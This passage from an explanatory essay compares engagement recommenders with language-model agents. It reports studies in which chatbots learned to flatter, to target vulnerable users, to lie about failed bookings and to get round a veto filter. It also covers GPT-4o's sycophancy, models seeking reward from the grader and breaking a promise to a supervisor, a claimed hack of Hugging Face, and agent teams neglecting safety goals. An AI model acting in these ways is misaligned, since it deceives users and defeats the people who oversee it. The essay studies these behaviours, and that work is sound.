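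*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a method closer to what a platform might use. Its model predicts from a person's history how they would respond to different recommendations, and a recommender trains on those predictions. Carroll and colleagues built a similar tool in 2022 to detect unwanted changes in users' tastes, but this one is meant to train better recommenders, and the paper doesn't test for manipulation.

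Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which some users deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions. A recommender that relies on changing people would gain less from them than from the passive users in the earlier simulations.

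Experiments on real platforms are also harder to interpret because the feed learns at the same time as the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed people more of one kind of content. If a feed has underestimated someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic and so gets little chance to correct the mistake. A temporary boost gives it new data, and it may keep showing more of the topic after the boost ends. The person's clicks could then change permanently even if their tastes never did. To distinguish a change in tastes from a change in the feed, researchers would have to measure people's tastes outside the feed, or put everyone in the same feed afterward, as zdgroff suggested for testing Russell's claim.

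Company experiments on reinforcement learning don't necessarily settle this question either. YouTube's paper on its own system reported gains in watch time. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the paper neither established that the gains came from taking later effects on users into account nor measured whether users' preferences had changed.

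## How agentic are the recommenders in use, and who does the optimizing?

YouTube's reinforcement learning system is trained on rewards that extend past the next click, but not past the same day. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of many programs that select candidate videos from millions. A separate model then ranks the candidates. The system gets no reward for a video that the user doesn't click. For a clicked video, the reward covers what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours.

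The largest gain in watch time that Chen and colleagues report, 0.85%, came from adjusting the training to account for YouTube showing many videos at once. The old and new versions had the same reward, so the comparison did not test whether looking ahead helps.

The training method also makes plans with several steps hard to learn. The system learns from records of what all of YouTube's recommenders showed in the past. To correct for this, it gives more weight to choices that it would make more often than they did:

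weight = chance that the new policy picks the video / chance that the old recommenders picked it

A full correction would also multiply by the corresponding ratio for every later choice. That product varies too much to be useful, so Chen and colleagues leave the later ratios out. The system therefore evaluates a video by what happened after it, when other recommenders were also choosing videos. In the earlier example of a feed that pushes partisan items, the first push lost 0.2 clicks, and the feed regained them with the next partisan item. If other recommenders chose the later items and picked a partisan one only a tenth of the time, regaining those clicks would take ten items on average. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several consecutive choices, which gives a learner more credit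 for sequences it would complete itself.

### Longer horizons on live platforms

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a fairer test of looking ahead. For three weeks, YouTube gave a small share of its users a ranking based on the total engagement expected over several days. Everyone else got the usual ranking, based on immediate engagement. Both models had the same network design and inputs. Users with the long-horizon ranking had consistently longer sessions.

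Looking ahead therefore improved results on a real platform, but the test doesn't show why. The feed may have shifted people's tastes, or it may have served them better. The latter happened in one of the paper's simulations, where the long-horizon learners got more engagement than the myopic one and also recommended better items, with an average quality of about −0.4 compared with −0.51.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send people push notifications. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a learner that either sends or drops each notification. It is rewarded when the person is active on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sends. The older software scored notifications by the clicks and interactions they were likely to get. The new learner estimates the long-term value of sending and of dropping, and sends if sending is better by a large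 enough margin. In a live test it performed about as well as the old system at first, then better as it retrained each day on the results of its own choices. A similar learner for people who manage Facebook pages trained on several weeks of data. Gauci and colleagues call the increase in activity significant but give no figures.

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. Among other things, the tool looks for a feature of the user's situation that the system's actions change and that also predicts reward. Without such a feature, the system gains nothing by looking ahead. This check is much like looking for the path in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagrams that runs from recommendations through interests to later clicks. The feature could be harmless, such as how many notifications someone has already had that day. But a platform that ran this check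 on its feed could find out whether its recommendations affect users in ways that a long-horizon learner might exploit.

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou went further and trained a learner to bring people back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner rewarded for shortening the time until a user next opens the app, as well as for watch time and interactions. The learner chooses videos indirectly, by weighting other models' predictions of eight kinds of response, such as long views, likes and comments. It sets these weights each time a user requests more videos, whereas X uses the same weights for everyone. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so a return to the app fourteen visits away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

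Kuaishou compared this learner with a standard automatic search for good weights. After about 100 days, users assigned to the learner were opening the app 0.45% more often, and 0.2% more people were using the app each day. The advantage grew over that period, perhaps because the learner was improving or because people were forming a habit, but the comparison can't separate these explanations. Kuaishou has since launched the learner in full.

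### Reinforcement learning without a long horizon

The newest recommenders, called *generative recommenders*, use a design taken from chatbots. They generate a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence, instead of scoring items from a list. Companies first train them to imitate past recommendations, then often use reinforcement learning to make high-reward items more likely. In the best-documented systems, the reward covers only one item at a time, so this training is less of a step toward agency than it may sound.

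*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's recommender. During training, the model proposes 512 videos for a user, and a second network gives each a "preference score" that combines signals such as clicks, likes and watch time. Time in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and by 1.24% on a lighter version of the app. The preference score replaced a sum with hand-tuned weights, but people still set weights when they train the network that produces the score.

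The next version also learned from real viewing. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), a video earns a point if the user watches it for unusually long compared with videos of similar length in their history, and loses a point if they click "dislike". The reward doesn't depend on what the user does later. The report argues that real feedback avoids *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Real feedback removes the errors of a learned score, but long viewing is still only a proxy for what people value.

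A learned score can also fail as a proxy for engagement itself. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one method improved some of the scores it trained on but did not significantly change engagement in a live test. A second method, which limited this training to cases where the score seemed reliable, raised dwell time by 0.23% in a separate test.

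Several of the reported gains owe little to reinforcement learning. The system in *GenRec* (2026), which the online retailer JD has fully deployed, increased clicks by 9.5% and purchases by 8.7%. The same model without reinforcement learning increased them by 8.5% and 7.3%. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a test on the Chinese wholesale site 1688 from September 24 to October 9, 2026. A model trained to imitate several "teacher" models raised the value of sales by 3.4% over the site's previous generative recommender.

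A company can increase the optimization pressure without retraining the recommender. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method for Kuaishou's live streams that steers a trained model toward items predicted to get more clicks as it generates recommendations. Over two weeks, the click rate rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%.

### Has a deployed system learned to change its users?

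None of these papers shows that a live recommender has tampered with its users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering is to compare a policy with what the same training would produce if people's tastes were fixed. None of the papers does this for a live policy, and none measures tastes by anything besides behavior on the platform.

The recommenders closest to agents are those whose reward depended directly on changing what people do. Kuaishou's system brought people back sooner, and Facebook's made them more active. Someone may reopen an app because the videos are good or because checking it has become a compulsion, and the system gets the same reward in both cases.

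The lack of evidence of manipulation isn't very reassuring, since nobody seems to have run the right test. But the live systems also have less scope for manipulation than the simulated ones did. YouTube's learner shared the feed with many others, and Kuaishou's could adjust only eight weights. The generative models can choose items much more freely, but the two OneRec systems' rewards didn't count later effects.

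### Three systems compared

We can use the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to compare these recommenders with a language-model agent, a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task. The scores below are rough judgments about typical systems.

| Characteristic | Click predictor | Long-horizon recommender | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Medium: nobody tells it which posts to favor, but it can only score them | Medium: it must also discover how a choice affects later visits | High: it receives a goal and works out the steps |
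| Directness of impact | High: its rankings reach users without an editor | High: the same is true here | Varies: some agents need a person's approval to act |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: the feed sorts by one score, but the model learns only to predict | High: training favors whatever raises total reward | High: it works toward the goal of its task |
| Long-term planning | Low: each prediction stands alone | Medium: its choices get credit for later results, but it has few kinds of choice | High: it can make a plan, carry it out and revise it |

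The click predictor and the long-horizon recommender differ most in planning, but both do one narrow job. The language-model agent can do a wider range of things. Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to choose the queries, open the papers and write up the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

The click predictor's scores also depend on how a company trains it. Chan and colleagues cite Krueger's experiments as evidence that some training procedures make even simple predictors more agentic.

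Kenton and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, a test much like the one for intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss. Suppose angry posts still drew as many clicks but stopped bringing people back the following week. A click predictor would keep recommending them, while a long-horizon recommender would learn to show fewer. A language-model agent might adapt without further training. For example, if it read that a command would permanently delete a user's files, it could choose another command.

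Whether a recommender passes this test depends on which effect we ask about, because a click predictor does adapt when immediate clicks fall. It also depends on what we count as part of the system. A recommender that has finished training won't adjust to a change in how people respond over the following weeks until someone retrains it, so it passes only if we include the training process. If we also include the company, even the click predictor passes, because employees who noticed people leaving would change the weights or replace the model.

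### Product testing as an outer loop

Companies improve their feeds by testing changes on users. Engineers propose a change, show it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's metrics with those of people who have the old version. If the metrics are better, the company usually gives the change to everyone. The new version then generates the data used to train later versions, which are tested the same way.

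This works much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which could make even myopic learners act as if they had a longer horizon. It can also detect very small effects. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports month-long tests with tens of millions of daily users in each group. One change boosted videos that people tend to like late in their viewing, and watch time rose by 0.13%. Together, the paper's changes improved a measure of retention by about 0.16%, equivalent to roughly a million more users a day.

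Engineers can keep a change without knowing why it works. If people come back more often because the feed has narrowed their tastes, the test results look the same as if they came back because the feed had improved. But the test must run long enough for such effects to show up in the company's metrics.

Unlike Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, this one includes people, who decide which changes to try and which numbers to compare, and who can reject a change even if it wins the comparison. For example, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a recommender for the video app Kwai in Brazil, which engineers built with separate parts for watch time, sharing and new videos, setting a fixed quota for each.

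Tests also often miss effects that take months to appear. In his guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan imagines people who quit an app for different reasons. One finds the recommendations dull, which the platform can tell from a lack of clicks. Another enjoys the feed but feels worse after a couple of hours, and a test can detect this if it tracks how many people open the app on later days. A third decides after six months that the app has brought no lasting benefit. By then the platform has made many other changes, and it can rarely run a test for that long. Facebook has run a few such long tests, and found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

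The last person likes the app but quits after reading about the harm it does to democracy. Comparing two groups of users can't measure this kind of harm, because both groups live in the same society. Product testing therefore doesn't directly select for feeds that avoid it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The history of Facebook's 2018 metric shows how people choose a proxy and what they do when it goes wrong. Narayanan reconstructed that history from the company's public statements and from documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen.

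In 2010 Facebook ranked posts by a formula that its engineers had written by hand. It combined the user's closeness to the poster with a weight for the type of post, such as a photo, and favored newer posts. By 2018 machine learning had taken over the predictions. Facebook then introduced "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The formula was roughly

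score = closeness to poster × Σ (weight of interaction × predicted probability of interaction)

Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like and put comments in the same category as reshares. Narayanan presumes that Facebook wanted to find posts that might go viral and spread them further.

An invented example shows the effect of giving a reshare a weight of 30 and a like a weight of 1. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a family photo and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, but a 4% chance of liking an outrageous rumor and a 1% chance of resharing it. If both come from equally close friends, the photo scores 0.13 and the rumor 0.34. With a reshare weight of 1.5, the photo would score 0.10 and the rumor 0.06.

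In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and many other kinds of harmful content. Narayanan concludes that the metric had the opposite of its intended effect, because posts that provoked outrage were reaching more people. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5.

However, the weight on comments stayed high, and starting an argument is a reliable way to get comments. Fox News had long done this, and one of its former social media producers described deliberately posting divisive content to draw comments. Narayanan thinks the cut may have backfired too, by giving an advantage to posts that provoke comments. Few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

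Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts directly. In early 2021 it surveyed users and trained models to predict which posts they would call "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The first successful version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. Facebook released a weaker version instead.

### Who was in control?

Narayanan believes Facebook's engineers have very little control over how their algorithm affects people. They can adjust only a few weights, and the results depend on how a vast number of users and authors respond. He argues that the engineers also limit themselves, because they want to stay neutral among posts that don't break the rules or come close to it, and they trust the algorithm to discover what people want. For example, he imagines that if someone suggested showing more career posts during working hours, an engineer would reply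 that people might secretly prefer to goof off.

Others blame managers more, because they think the managers knew what they were choosing. Zuckerberg commented on the appeal of borderline posts in 2018, the same year as the metric, so he knew that engagement could favor posts people dislike. The "bad for the world" model is better evidence, because Facebook turned down a remedy that worked after learning that it would reduce visits. Narayanan partly agrees. He sees some truth in the explanation that platforms avoid fixing their feeds to protect their profits, and he says they deliberately rely on users' automatic reactions.

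These views conflict less than they seem, because people can fail to foresee a harm and later decide to tolerate it. Facebook's staff may not have known in 2018 what a weight of 30 would do. By 2019 they knew that viral posts were a problem, so leaving the weight alone after that was a decision. When they did change it, they couldn't be sure of the result, so Narayanan is right that they couldn't control the feed precisely. But they had some control, and in at least one case the company chose not to use all of it.

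The case is weaker as evidence of motive. People might have opened the app less because the first model buried some posts they valued, and Facebook may have considered this. The leaked documents cover only part of the company's reasoning.

Kuaishou's experiments provide clearer evidence that a company's choice of reward matters, because they kept the platform and the basic software the same. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, training on the learned preference score raised comments on Kuaishou by 15.5%, while training on viewing time raised them by only 0.9%. Time in the app rose by almost the same amount in both cases (0.27% and 0.30%), so a company that looked only at that measure would have had little reason to prefer either reward.

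### Does calling a feed an agent excuse the company?

If people make so many of the important choices, describing the software as an agent could help them avoid blame. Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that hides human agency. The critics worry that people will believe AI systems became what they are without human intervention. That belief would also obscure the often exploitative labor of building them.

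Chan and colleagues share these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if we rule out machine agency in advance, we won't notice when we are handing our own agency over to machines. They still hold people responsible, comparing companies to employers. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent. They would also examine the economic incentives and company culture that influence what individual developers build.

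The comparison with employers fits Facebook's feed well. The company chose the weights, could replace the software at any time, and had evidence of harm while the feed was still running. An employer in that position could hardly excuse itself by saying its employee acted independently.

This reply shows that software can be an agent without its makers escaping responsibility, but people may still assume that calling it an agent excuses them. There is some evidence that they don't. In a survey about fictional robots that Chan and colleagues cite, respondents tended to hold developers morally responsible rather than the machines. The critics' concern is more serious for a click predictor than for a language-model agent, because a click predictor has less agency. Calling a click-predicting feed an agent explains little about why outrage spread on Facebook, and it leaves out the people who decided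 that a reshare should count as much as thirty likes.

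## What happens when user approval trains a language model?

Chatbots collect approval much as feeds collect likes. ChatGPT lets users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use these ratings in training. If feeds do harm because they select for a poor proxy, a language model trained on approval should go wrong in similar ways. It also has more ways to win approval than a feed does, because it writes what the user reads and can flatter, argue or lie.

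The most familiar result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Companies have mostly trained chatbots on the judgments of paid raters, who may already encourage some sycophancy. Users' ratings are free and plentiful, and they show what keeps customers happy, so companies have good commercial reasons to train on them too.

### Learning from simulated users

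Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot from Meta, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers in four settings. After each round, they trained the chatbot to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected ratings on the new version.

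| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant short-term experience after choosing the harmful option | To leave out the risks |
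| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

Very little of this required planning. The therapy and politics conversations were a single exchange long, so the chatbot had no later reward to work toward. Only the advice setting resembled the user tampering in simulated recommenders, because there the chatbot influenced what the user did next, which changed a later rating. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two.

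In a second experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from details in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still pick them out when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. This split earns higher ratings than treating everyone the same, because harmful encouragement pleases the 2% but annoys other users. The behavior is easy to miss, since a check of 50 conversations chosen at random has about a 36% chance of including none of the targeted users.

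Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem, because the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even at 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better. The second safeguard used another language model to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the vetoes stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and politics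 settings, the vetoes removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed their ratings to be exploitable, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. That number is less important because the model learned the behavior even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it.

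### GPT-4o in April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised terrible ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI published accounts of the episode on April 29 and May 2. In the second, it acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

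The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the ratings, then

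honest answer = 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w

The honest answer earns more reward overall as long as w is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training favors flattery, even though the honest answer's lead on the main reward is unchanged.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its launch checks and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers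 looked good.

The episode fits Williams and colleagues' results, but OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish a test of the ratings alone, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The company's decisions also mattered, because managers trusted its live comparison over the testers who had doubts. That comparison measured approval, which was one of the things OpenAI had trained the model to get.

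### Costs that arrive after the rating

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because users could see it. Other effects of a chatbot may take months to appear, and a rating given right after an answer can't reflect them.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), calls this problem "alignment myopia". Developers assume that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable proxy for what will benefit them over time. The paper reviews research on how the two differ. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI made them more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Other research suggests that sycophantic advice about a quarrel leaves people feeling less responsible for it and less willing to make up. Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, and the benefit may last for people who already have friends, but some users become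 dependent on the chatbots.

Feeds have had the same problem with short-term signals, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos showed. The evidence for chatbots is less direct. Denton and colleagues offer a review and an argument, not a new experiment, and they say that training on immediate preferences is only one of the causes. For example, a doctor who relies on a chatbot might lose skills just as fast even if the chatbot never flattered anyone.

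They want developers to train for long-term well-being instead. This would count delayed harms that ratings miss. But it could also reward a chatbot for changing what people want, as Carroll and colleagues showed for recommenders, so a long-term measure would need to be much harder for the chatbot to influence than a thumbs-up.

### Competing for an audience

A language model can also learn by competing for attention, which is closer to what happens on a feed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred, and the model trained on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned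 to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check them against the product description or the article. One model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

The table shows one kind of harm from each setting, for models trained with text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as harmful.

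| Setting and harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
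| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in most cases even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou summarize the fifth row as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which sounds more dramatic than a rise from under 2% of posts to under 5%. They also pair two headline figures that don't belong together, because the 6.3% gain in sales comes from one training method and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the other.

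The table also shows no fixed relationship between honesty and success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more engaging and more accurate. The same selection can help or harm, as in the earlier example of a feed that only sorts.

El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants chose between product descriptions from the original Llama and the trained one, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The model's skill at appealing to simulated customers therefore carried over to real ones, at least for sales.

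### Pleasing the grader

None of these models needed to know it was being scored. Williams and colleagues let some of their chatbots reason in private before answering, and the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely mentioned winning approval. However, it may not have reflected how the models reached their answers.

A newer problem is that language models can reason about the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A click predictor can't do this because its inputs describe users and posts and contain nothing about how it is trained. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how companies train and test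 language models, and it can use that text to infer what a grader probably checks.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains how reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A well-known game-playing agent drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. It exploited its reward but wasn't seeking reward, because it had no concept of what a reward is. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, might not hack its reward at all. For example, it might notice that it could rig the tests for a program it is writing, but write the program properly only because it expects that the grader would probably catch it.

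That makes reward-seeking hard to observe. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, an obedient model and a reward-seeking one do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks, according to which the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and compared them:

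grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

The gap should be near zero for a model that ignores the grader and negative for one that puts users first, since users' preferences are always the opposite of the grader's. Both copies receive text about both styles, so the mention of comprehensions alone can't produce a gap.

They applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that developed its abilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader against users and developers more often as the run went on. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap between the two changed comparatively little. The models were therefore becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority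 in general.

The effects were larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

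In both rows, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would score well, so a developer who tested it only in that case would have thought training had improved it.

How these models changed is as important as how much they changed. A feed adapts only after retraining on new clicks, but the o3 versions changed their behavior after training on documents that described a grader's preferences, without being rewarded for following them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's post about the study, gives a smaller example that needed no such training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader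 and answered 4.

A better proxy would only partly solve this. Even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could behave differently once it believed that nobody was grading it. Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, blames reward-seeking for an incident in which AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Meinke argues that training had surely not rewarded that particular act, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. This is one researcher's interpretation, given in a short online comment.

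Meinke also writes that models now tend to become reward-seeking in general, but the evidence is mixed. In the o3 study, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The effect was much smaller in a similar reward hacker based on another model, Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so we can't infer from their results how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

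### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody set out to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Call a response's *growth* its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the traits of each response stay fixed, then

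change in average trait = covariance of growth and trait

The covariance is positive when the probability of responses with more of the trait tends to grow faster. For example, suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and one training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other answers by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24%. This increase is the same whether users rewarded the flattery or rewarded long answers that happened to contain it. In simulations, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the rewards fixed and changed only which responses carried the trait. The models' rewards improved identically in every run, but the trait developed differently, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told the runs apart.

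Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

A simple invented example shows why. Suppose a language model can earn its reward either through a habit that works in only one environment or through reward-seeking (working out what the grader wants), which works in all of them. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. Training runs for 1,000 steps, and at each step, every strategy that would have earned the reward has its weight multiplied by 1.01.

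Training lasts 1,000 steps in all three cases. With one environment, the habit and reward-seeking grow equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. With two environments, each habit is reinforced for only 500 steps, while reward-seeking is reinforced for all 1,000, and each habit ends up about seven times as likely as reward-seeking. With ten, each habit is reinforced for 100 steps, and reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as likely as any one habit.

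*Physics of RL* also concludes from its own toy model that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Both toy models assume that reasoning about the grader works as well as a specialized habit. A real model might guess wrong about what the grader will reward, or learn a different general strategy, such as doing what the user asked. A model can also exploit its training without becoming a reward-seeker. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four games with built-in loopholes, including a flawed proxy metric, and the models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

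### Agents that build the recommender

Language models now also write the software that ranks content, which puts them in the position of the engineers at Facebook or YouTube. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested single agents and teams of nine, all running on Anthropic models. In one task, the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh reducing misinformation against getting more views. In another, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the business goal they were given, so they had to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

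Teams did worse than single agents on the safety goal in both tasks. In the sepsis task, the safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required catching at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each would bring the average to $1,080, which is over the limit. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not have larger gaps on every task. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model.

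Nobody had trained these agents on views or approval for the experiment, so the explanation for flattering chatbots doesn't apply to them. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. A manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders tended to stay within their parts, so they were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Keeping to an assignment is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do damage.

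Having the agents review one another's code didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat. In the sepsis task, the gap closed reliably only when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one coder was responsible for meeting them and could change any file.

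## Are recommenders a preview of misaligned agents?

A chatbot that flatters people for good ratings resembles a feed that shows them bait for clicks. Some people draw a broader conclusion from resemblances like this, which is that feeds have already shown us on a small scale what misaligned AI agents will do. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Engagement feeds harm people because they optimize a proxy.
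2. Companies train AI agents on proxies too.
3. When an agent does harm, it will be for the same reason.
4. More capable systems will fail in the same way as feeds, but more severely.

If all four are true, fixing feeds is also good practice for aligning agents.

### The case for practicing on feeds

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon urged effective altruists, who look for the problems where money and effort do the most good, to work on recommenders. They argued that this work would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

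Their main reason was that aligning a recommender and aligning an AGI involve some of the same problems. Both systems have to work out what people value from limited feedback, and both have to withstand manipulation. Vendrov and Nixon thought there was no better test of resistance to manipulation than a large recommender, because intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack the big platforms. Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers could quickly find out which ideas work.

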